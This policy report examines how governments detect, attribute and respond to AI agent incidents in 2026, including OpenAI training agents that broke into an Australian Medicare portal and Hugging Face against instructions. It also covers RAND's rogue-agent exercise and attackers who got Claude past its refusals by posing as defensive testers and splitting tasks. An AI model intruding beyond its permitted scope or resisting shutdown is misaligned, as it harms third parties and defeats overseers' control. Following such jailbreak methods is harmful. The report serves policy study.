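Albanese also promised a regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". Charlton had said in September that the government wanted to introduce legislation before the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. By November Albanese was planning to introduce it in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. For at least several months, developers can still choose whether to report that their agents have entered an Australian system.

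The review's most far-reaching proposals concerned criminal law. It asked the Attorney-General's Department, the Home Affairs department and the federal police to consider penalties for the worst breaches of the new rules, and a separate offence for a company whose model does harm that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent.

An offence of this kind would address the gap left by the Morris case, since a developer can deny intending its agent's break-in. Under the Australian proposal, prosecutors would instead have to show that the developer had been careless about a harm it could have prevented. Government sources thought OpenAI had probably not broken existing Australian law. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

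Some of the recommendations concern Australia's own conduct, including better information sharing during AI incidents and closer contact with the leading developers. Albanese said that national standards, due by the end of the year, would also specify how a company must notify the government, according to HeadTopics. The method of notification matters because a strict deadline achieves little if a company sends its report to an inbox that nobody checks at the weekend.

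### Objections to mandatory reporting

Some of the resistance is about money. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* reports that threatening executives with prison could discourage companies from building data centres in Australia. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the government wants those data centres and that OpenAI is already involved in a very large one outside Sydney. The risk of losing investment is a fair argument against harsh criminal penalties but a weak one against mandatory reporting, since both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. Companies sometimes support a law in general and then fight its details, so their support will mean more once a draft law specifies a deadline and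 a fine.

Deciding what counts as an incident is a harder problem. Models often misbehave during training, and most of this misbehaviour affects nobody outside the company. If "misaligned behaviour" covers all of it, regulators will receive thousands of reports and may miss the serious ones. If the law covers only serious harm, it will have the same gap as California's. A better trigger might be any unauthorised access to a computer outside the developer's network, however slight the damage. That would have covered Medicare, Hugging Face and the New South Wales database, and a company could apply it without first judging how bad the harm was.

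Penalties can also discourage companies from searching thoroughly for incidents, since they may be fined for what they find. OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion only because it reviewed its own training records. Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, which should help. The protection would work better alongside a duty to monitor agents as they run. Without that duty, the least careful developer would have the fewest incidents on record because it would detect the fewest.

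A short deadline also means that early reports will be incomplete and sometimes wrong. Charlton wanted reports to be both prompt and complete, but OpenAI was still checking basic facts about the Hugging Face attack more than two weeks after it ended. A law can require a brief warning within a day or two, naming the affected system and a person to call, and a full account some weeks later. The government can close a portal on the warning alone, but it needs the full account before it can fairly decide whether to penalise the company.

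## Telling an uncontrolled AI agent from an attack by a state

Australia knew whose agent had entered the Medicare portal only because OpenAI eventually told it. A government that isn't told has to work out who attacked it, perhaps while the attack is still going on. If it blames a rival state for something an uncontrolled agent did, it may threaten a country whose help it needs.

An attack by an uncontrolled AI agent is easy to mistake for one by a state. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face at first suspected a deliberate attack by a leading AI laboratory, presumably a Chinese one, according to Open Forum's *Running amok*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later joked that the attack had indeed come from a leading laboratory. The intruder's skill correctly suggested such a laboratory, but did not show which country it was in or whether anyone there had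 wanted the attack.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a crisis exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours, and the format allows for 10 to 16 players. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis, and had to recommend a course of action. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

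In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power systems. A fictional intelligence report described similar attacks worldwide, but nobody told the players who was responsible.

The second turn was set a week later. The players heard that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and had begun taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals, and the agents didn't communicate.

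All four groups spent part of the first turn arguing about who was responsible, especially whether China was involved. Players said that an attack from China would be an act of war, and that they would want an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an uncontrolled agent was responsible, they would want to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

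The players thought they couldn't combine these responses. The United States would find it very difficult to mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Chinese officials for close cooperation on network security. The order probably matters too, although the exercise didn't test it. A government that asks for help first can still mobilise a few days later, but if it mobilises first, it may find that nobody will cooperate. The risk of asking first is that, if China did attack, it could use the delay.

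Players in all four runs also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said uncertainty would push them toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive action, even if that action caused disruption.

Uncertainty had the opposite effect in another set of cyberwar exercises, described in a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025). Players in its China and Russia scenarios held back from quick retaliation because they weren't sure who had attacked them. One player said they needed to "hurry up and wait". The two results are compatible because these players were unsure about the culprit, which made retaliation look reckless, while players in the earlier exercises were unsure about the next attack and saw more risk in waiting. A real president would have both doubts, and officials under pressure to act might settle on a culprit before they had the evidence.

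### Steps that don't depend on who did it

The players also looked for measures that would be right whoever was to blame, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They suggested that the government should

- strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications systems,
- isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and
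- plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

A state can do all of this at home without accusing anyone, which is an advantage in the first hours. But calling the isolation of data centres "no-regret" understates the harm, since the businesses and hospitals that rely on them would lose service too. The players also doubted that the United States could shut down systems selectively. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable and had to fall back on the government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies would have to do much of the work, and some of the robots come from foreign manufacturers.

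Once the players knew that agents were responsible, every group wanted to counterattack, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, and a back channel to China set up beforehand by officials. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so a government might not be able to trust its usual communication lines.

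The players also wanted to understand the agent's goals and how to communicate with it. Its goals mattered because an agent pursuing a narrow task might stop if someone cancelled the task or gave it the answer, while one trying to stay in operation would have little reason to stop. The players had no way to tell which kind of agent they were facing.

### How much weight the exercise can bear

Four runs are too few to show how American officials in general would behave. Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

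Nobody measured whether better attribution led to better decisions. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts then identified the questions that the players' judgments seemed to depend on. The story followed a script, so a group that wanted to confront China in the first turn never faced an angry Chinese government in the second. Smith and colleagues propose future runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly, which would be a much better test of how much attribution helps.

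The design also made players likely to want faster attribution, because RAND withheld the attacker's identity and asked them how they would handle the uncertainty. The large differences between the policies they chose for each suspect are more informative. The scenario was severe because the researchers chose to emphasise loss of control. In the second turn, players were told for certain who was responsible, which a real government might not know after a week, or ever.

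The players unsurprisingly suspected China first, since they were all advising an American president. Officials elsewhere may start with different suspicions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In their scenario, criminals exploited a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks that the government had no part in. The American scenario didn't include this combination.

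Players in another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, considered a race to build AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in a report for the *Infinite Potential* series, found that players who believed the first country to build it would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The two exercises had different scenarios, so comparing them can't establish why the players responded differently. But the contrast makes sense, because cooperating to prevent accidents doesn't help a government that fears its rival will win the race.

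### What attribution has to establish

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution. Technical attribution establishes where an operation came from and how it worked. Political attribution is a public declaration of blame, often based on intelligence. Legal attribution means that the law treats an act as the state's own.

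A government can publicly accuse a rival state on political grounds alone. But it can take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, only in response to a wrongful act that the law attributes to that state.

Investigators of an attack by an AI agent first have to establish which computers the attack came from and which model was running on them. The victim's records usually contain network addresses and traces of the tools, but an agent may work through machines it has already broken into, so the address may belong to another victim. Investigators may not even know that they are looking for an agent. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack resulted from novel AI capabilities or conventional methods.

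A government then has to find out who was running the agent. It could have been the developer, a customer using it through an account, or a thief who had stolen the weights. Account records can identify a customer, but they won't exist if someone is running a downloaded model on their own machines. The number of agents makes the search harder. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes one group of systems in which 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each.

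Intent is the hardest thing to establish. Investigators need to know what instructions the agent received, whether a person approved its steps, and whether anyone tried to stop it once the break-in had begun. Whoever ran the agent holds most of this evidence. A state that ordered an attack has a strong reason to claim that its agent malfunctioned, and after the incidents of 2026 other governments can't simply dismiss that claim. Because a guilty state would say the same thing, a state whose agent really did malfunction can prove its innocence only by opening its records.

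### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a case in which people directed the AI agents. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

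The attackers chose the targets themselves. Claude's training makes it refuse harmful requests, so they pretended to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless.

Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. At its busiest it made several requests a second, far faster than a person could. It also made mistakes, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

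In the attack described in Anthropic's report, people approved the main steps. They decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, when to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes.

Those few minutes are strong evidence of intent, because they show that a person looked at what the agent had found and told it to continue. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) contrasts this case with the Hugging Face attack, which apparently had no malicious human behind it and no step-by-step direction. The share of the work a machine does is therefore a poor guide to who is responsible, since a state could be directing an agent that carries out 99 percent of an attack.

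The victims would have had trouble seeing that people were directing Claude, because the attackers gave it their approvals out of the victims' sight and relied mostly on freely available security tools. A victim would have noticed rapid automated probing and the use of stolen passwords, but an uncontrolled agent can do both of these too.

Even the developer's records can mislead an investigator. The spies claimed to be running a security test, and OpenAI's agents really were taking part in one when they attacked Hugging Face, so someone who read only the opening instructions could confuse the two cases. Better evidence of a state attack is that people picked real organisations as targets, without permission, and approved the attack at each stage.

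Anthropic had much of this evidence because the attackers used its service, but it still took ten days to map the full extent of the operation, longer than the week between the two turns of RAND's exercise. A government without access to the developer's records would probably need more time, especially if the agent were spreading.

Anthropic's account is good evidence that people directed the attack, but much weaker evidence of which state was involved. Anthropic calls the attackers a "Chinese state-sponsored group" but doesn't publish why it thinks so. It may have good reasons, such as protecting its detection methods, but outsiders can't check the conclusion. Just Security treats the link to China as Anthropic's claim. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* adds that the operation's impact is unknown. A government would need more evidence before it punished China for the attack.

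Just Security also describes an attack on several Mexican government agencies, which began in December 2025 and used Claude, and an AI-assisted attack on Taiwan, which Taiwan announced in August 2026. Suspicion for the second attack fell on groups linked to China. A government that has seen several attacks of this kind will reasonably suspect a state first and may be slow to believe that the next one was an accident.

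### When a state is responsible for a company's agent

If investigators trace an agent to a private company in another country, the main rules for deciding whether that country's government is responsible are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but Chen and colleagues say states and courts widely accept the rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states through their established practice.

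A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as a military cyber command or an intelligence agency, and of companies when they use governmental powers given to them by domestic law. Otherwise, a private group's conduct counts as the state's if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control". Regulating a developer or buying its products would hardly amount to effective control of a particular act by one of its agents.

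By these rules, the United States probably isn't directly responsible for the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI is a private company and there is no public sign that American officials directed the agent. The same rules would apply in principle to a Chinese company's runaway agent, though foreign governments might doubt the company's independence. If a state directed the 2025 espionage campaign, it was that state's act, however much of the work Claude did.

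The answer changes if a government runs the agent. State organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions still act for the state. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military cyber officer who disables another country's power grid without permission. In *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, Marques (2026) argues that a state which deploys AI for cyber operations is also responsible for the effects it could reasonably have foreseen. He cites Stuxnet, malware that reportedly targeted particular industrial control systems but spread well beyond them. On this view, a military can't escape responsibility by saying that its agent went rogue, particularly if it hadn't tested the agent properly.

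Marques wants courts to look at effects, causation and foreseeability instead of intent, because even the designers of an AI system may be unable to explain what it did. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* similarly treats such systems as tools that people use. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* is more sceptical, arguing that the rules on attribution depend on identifiable human intent.

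The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) summarises a workshop where experts also disagreed. Some thought existing law was generally sufficient because AI changes the scale of cyber operations but not their nature. Others wanted to keep revisiting the question as the technology develops. They mostly discussed armed conflict, so their views apply only loosely to a company's accident in peacetime.

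Marques has the better argument about agents that a state deploys, because an official decided to deploy them and can answer for that decision. His approach is less helpful for a private company's agent, because there may be no official who decided anything. The company may have been careless if it could have foreseen what the agent would do, but that doesn't make the agent's actions an act of state.

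The effects of an attack also don't identify the attacker. Marques explains that a cyber operation may count as a use of force if it causes death, injury, physical destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. The fictional attack on Los Angeles would qualify if a state had carried it out, while the Medicare intrusion fell far below that threshold. But 26 deaths are just as consistent with an accident as with an act of war. Leaders face the most pressure to use force after the worst attacks, even if they don't know who was responsible.

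### The disputed duty to prevent harm

A victim state can make the more modest complaint that the host state failed to stop a private company's agent from doing harm abroad. Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for legal scholars, presents this as an alternative to attributing an AI system's conduct directly to a state. The complaint relies on each state's duty not to allow "knowingly its territory to be used" for acts against other states' rights. The standard of care, called due diligence, requires serious effort but not success, so a host state that did everything it reasonably could hasn't breached it, even if the agent still escaped.

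Attribution is much easier when the victim state claims a breach of due diligence. Schmid and Erceiş (2023) argue in *The Attribution of Omissions* that attributing a failure to act is far more straightforward than states seem to realise. The victim has to show that the host state's authorities should have acted and didn't, but it doesn't have to show that the state controlled the agent. Because those authorities are already part of the state, the dispute is then about what they knew and what they could have done.

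It is less clear whether the duty applies to AI agents. According to an analysis in Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy agents on their territory. On this reading, the duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse, and protects companies and individuals abroad as well as states. But governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace or just good practice.

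The best argument for such a duty is that, without it, a host state could profit from its AI industry while other countries suffer the harm from its accidents. But a broad duty could make a government answerable for mistakes in software it has never seen, or push it to supervise private companies very closely. A small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre may not know what the models there are doing. The fairest version would require more of the country that can regulate the developer. The country with the data centre would mainly have to cut off the agent when warned about it.

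Much also depends on the word "knowingly". OpenAI didn't discover the Medicare intrusion until August, so the American government can hardly have known about it in June. After the summer of 2026, the government did know that agents in training could break into foreign systems. Lawyers can dispute whether this general knowledge is enough or a state must know about the particular agent, but a second intrusion of this kind would be harder to excuse.

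These rules apply to states and largely don't cover the developer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about human rights law, under which private developers have no obligation to take precautions against AI risks. A victim therefore has to pursue the company under domestic law, where liability is hard to establish for software that acts without orders. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but the law currently treats an agent very differently.

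Due diligence is still useful when a victim state doesn't yet know whether it is facing an accident or an attack. The victim can tell the host state what the agent is doing and ask it to stop the agent and preserve the records, without accusing it of anything. An innocent host can agree without admitting fault. If the host refuses, it can no longer claim that it didn't know, and the victim has more reason to suspect a deliberate attack.

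## How governments contact AI developers and what they can ask for

A government that knows which company's agent it is dealing with can call that company, and it needs no law to do so. But the company can refuse, answer late, or answer only part of the question.

Officials can ask the company to stop an active agent, keep the records, and explain how the agent got in, what it copied and whether it left any software behind. Before any incident, they can ask to test the company's models.

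### Testing agreements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute both test models from the leading companies under voluntary agreements. CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. These agreements gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. The testers try to get a model to do dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack. They report what they find to the developer, which decides what to fix.

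Government contact with a developer can lead to quick fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day.

The agreements did not prevent the Medicare intrusion. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Testers who first see a model shortly before its release can't stop it from breaking into something during training months earlier. To prevent that, they would have to work inside the company during training. An Australian parliamentary committee now proposes something close to this, giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems,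 according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

Australia's AI Safety Institute has begun testing advanced systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the national plan that set up the institute in late 2025 gave it A$30 million and an advisory role without statutory powers. For unreleased models, it therefore depends on what companies agree to show it.

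American intelligence agencies also want a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. The agencies know more about foreign hackers than a standards body does, but a company that sells to foreign governments may be reluctant to let them test its models.

### Australia and OpenAI, from the first email to the hearing

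OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. In it, OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model took personal information or kept access, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

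That is a fairly good technical notice, but it went to the inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff opened it on a Friday afternoon, began checking on Monday whether the flaw was real, and confirmed it on Tuesday, 15 September. Information Age found from documents tabled in parliament that the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

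Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said the company hadn't gone to ministers because its people saw "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, the Kenyan broadcaster KBC reported in *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. In computer security, whoever finds a flaw normally reports it to the people who can repair it. That practice was a poor fit here because OpenAI's own software had used the flaw to enter a foreign government's system, and ministers had to decide how to respond.

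The contact moved to a higher level after Prime Minister Albanese made the case public on 24 September and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Within five days of the announcement, OpenAI had apologised and agreed to send Kwon to the parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

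Altman declined to appear. Kwon was senior enough to show that OpenAI took the matter seriously, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* observes, though Altman would have drawn far more attention. Altman was also the best person to say whether he had known about the intrusion when he reportedly met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, shortly before the email, and the committee could not ask him.

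Kwon apologised at the start of the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". He promised immediate notice and regular updates in future. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

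By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. It was reviewing agent tests going back to November 2025. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated chips and cost more than US$500,000 a day.

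As with Anthropic's search, the committee had to take all of this on trust, including Kwon's statement that OpenAI knew of no further Australian incidents. Kwon also sensibly suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites.

The hearing did have consequences. Six days later, the committee sent its early recommendations to Albanese, and the government said the safety requirements it announced on 10 November were in line with them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that, in response to a question from independent MP Kate Chaney, the federal police said they saw "no identified need for further law enforcement action at this stage". On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Much of what the public knows about the September delay comes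 from these files, which OpenAI had no say in releasing.

The committee's final report contains 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself. One would stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information that it had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found.

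### When the developer is under another country's law

Australia had no practical way to make Altman fly to Sydney, and it couldn't send inspectors to OpenAI's California offices. Kwon came because OpenAI wanted to repair its standing with the Australian public and government. Publicity seems to have helped, since OpenAI apologised publicly only in the week after Albanese's announcement.

Investment gives governments and AI developers something to bargain with. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee in writing that Australia would have to change its copyright law to encourage them to build data centres and train models there. The government says it won't weaken copyright, but it has looked at changes that would compensate at least some rights holders when companies train on their work. Australia's main cyber security agencies want models trained locally because they think it would give the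 government "access and influence" with the companies.

A company with staff and machines in Australia would find it much harder to ignore an Australian official. But a government that has worked hard to attract a data centre may hesitate to punish the company that uses it. OpenAI isn't expected to face any consequences for the Medicare intrusion, according to HeadTopics. The gap in existing law probably explains this better than the hope of investment does, but the next case will come after Australia has closed that gap, and the government will then have to choose between punishing the company and protecting the investment.

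A country can also rely on testers in other countries. The committee suggests that laboratories training their models abroad could meet Australia's requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. American or British staff would examine the model, and Australia would use their results. This is cheaper than sending Australians to California and probably more acceptable to the companies. But Australia would learn only as much as its partners did, and they have access mostly because the companies agreed to it.

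Australia is a rich American ally where OpenAI wants to do business. A poorer country with few paying customers and no data centres to offer could still write to the company and complain in public, but it would have much less reason to expect OpenAI to send a senior executive within two weeks.

### Leaders and chief executives

A president or minister can call a chief executive, who can halt a training run that day. But leaders can only ask about what they already suspect. If Marles did meet Altman in early September, he did not know there was anything to ask about.

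President Trump obtained general promises from leading technology companies at a meeting on 29 September, where their heads signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions about safety standards, according to Outlook India. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

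Of these three commitments, the audits could matter most, because an outside auditor with access to a company's training records might find the next intrusion sooner than OpenAI found the one at Medicare. But an auditor normally reports to the company that hired it. None of the three is a promise to warn the victim of an intrusion, and a foreign government can't invoke an accord that it isn't party to.

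The administration seems content to let the companies take the lead. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said a few days later that people at the laboratories "have to accept responsibility", according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. He also called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful. His criticism could discourage the frankness that a voluntary system depends on.

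Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also spoke, telling the council that agents from leading companies had "behaved in an unacceptably dangerous manner, contrary to instructions", according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

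A briefing like this lets governments that would never get a private meeting hear directly from the executives. It is poorly suited to reporting a particular intrusion, because the victim may not have fixed the flaw yet. The council also can't use a briefing to inspect a company's records or require anyone to return with answers.

### The American task force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He is a corporate lawyer who helped set up his old firm's cybersecurity practice and led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, from 2017 to 2020, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

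The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. The group is also meant to consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

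The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, citing Reuters. The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027. It will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation.

Michael is responsible for protocols under which laboratories would report cyber incidents to the government. The reported charter also proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. A legal requirement would change much more than the protocols would, because a company can ignore a protocol.

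So far the task force has mostly held discussions. At a meeting in November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share information about cyber threats. Members also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could disclose attacks without fear of legal trouble. They didn't say whether new rules would follow, and the administration has not announced any mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

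Clayton's public statements suggest that he wants to avoid a broad new law. He rejects pausing development of more advanced models because other countries would continue. He also thinks that existing consumer protection and product liability laws, along with the Justice Department and other agencies, can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He expects rules to develop through dialogue, and compares the task to promoting both aviation and air safety, or to the SEC's work of promoting investment while protecting investors.

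His comparisons support stricter rules than he seems to want. American airlines have to report accidents, and listed companies have to disclose important events to their investors within days. The SEC also brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while Clayton ran it. Both systems involve plenty of dialogue, but companies aren't allowed to keep a crash or a large loss secret.

Democrats in Congress doubt that the task force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. It is too early to tell, because the report isn't due for more than two months. Clayton will deliver his findings to a president who dislikes regulation, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Congress may be drafting regulation when he reports.

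### The argument over voluntary cooperation

In November 2025, a year before that meeting, Egan, Michaels and Withers warned in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) paper, that the American government depended too heavily on what companies chose to tell it. They found that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise in advanced AI. The United States had about three quarters of the world's compute, and private owners held almost 94 percent of American compute. They wrote that voluntary commitments to share information already faced hurdles and would probably not be enough as companies came to have more to lose by being open.

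Reporting an intrusion has had worse consequences for companies since the summer of 2026. A company that reports one can now expect headlines, a parliamentary hearing and perhaps a lawsuit.

Events since the CNAS report only partly support its warning. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations, some of which would probably never have found out on their own. But AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, as IBTimes UK notes.

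Egan and colleagues wanted the White House science office and CAISI to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, in case voluntary efforts fell short. They also recommended more money for CAISI, regular exercises that bring officials and companies together, and better legal protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection deserves more attention than it gets, because people inside OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion for weeks before Australia did.

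Voluntary contact is worth keeping partly because it is fast. An official can phone a company without first establishing which law applies, and a company can send a warning before its lawyers have settled whether it must. The stronger reason is that governments need the companies' expertise. Even a regulator with a legal right to all 50 petabytes of OpenAI's data would need OpenAI's engineers to make sense of it, and those engineers will find more if they want to help than if they act only under subpoena.

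Supporters of voluntary contact also argue that companies are more candid when they don't fear a fine. That is probably true, but governments can reduce that fear without making reporting optional. The Australian committee's proposal would require companies to report but bar regulators from using the report itself to punish them.

The main objection is that the company decides what to tell the government and when, and the government can't see that decision. OpenAI may have sincerely wanted more facts first, but a company can give that reason for almost any delay. Kwon himself told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its own voluntary conduct, and that a legal framework would set "clear expectations".

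The cases suggest that voluntary contact works reasonably well once both sides know about an incident, but is a poor way for a government to find out about one. It makes sense to require the first warning by law and leave much of the technical work that follows to cooperation. Even then, cooperation depends on the developer keeping records and caring what the government thinks of it. OpenAI and Anthropic do both, at least for now, but a company that wants nothing from Australia can ignore its requests.

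## Orders, investigations and access bans against developers

In June 2026 the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models within hours. The government used an export law because no AI safety law gave it that power. Governments also have slower ways to compel a developer, such as demanding its records, fining it or keeping its model off the market.

### The June order against Anthropic

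Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

Anthropic received the government's letter at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. This was legally a licence requirement, so Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission before giving a foreigner access and faced penalties for doing so without it, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports. The company had no reliable way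 to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

A jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards, had led to the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason. He warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which draws on a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

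The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. In Anthropic's own later tests, eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, could all write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable before its release. If so, the government reversed itself within three days.

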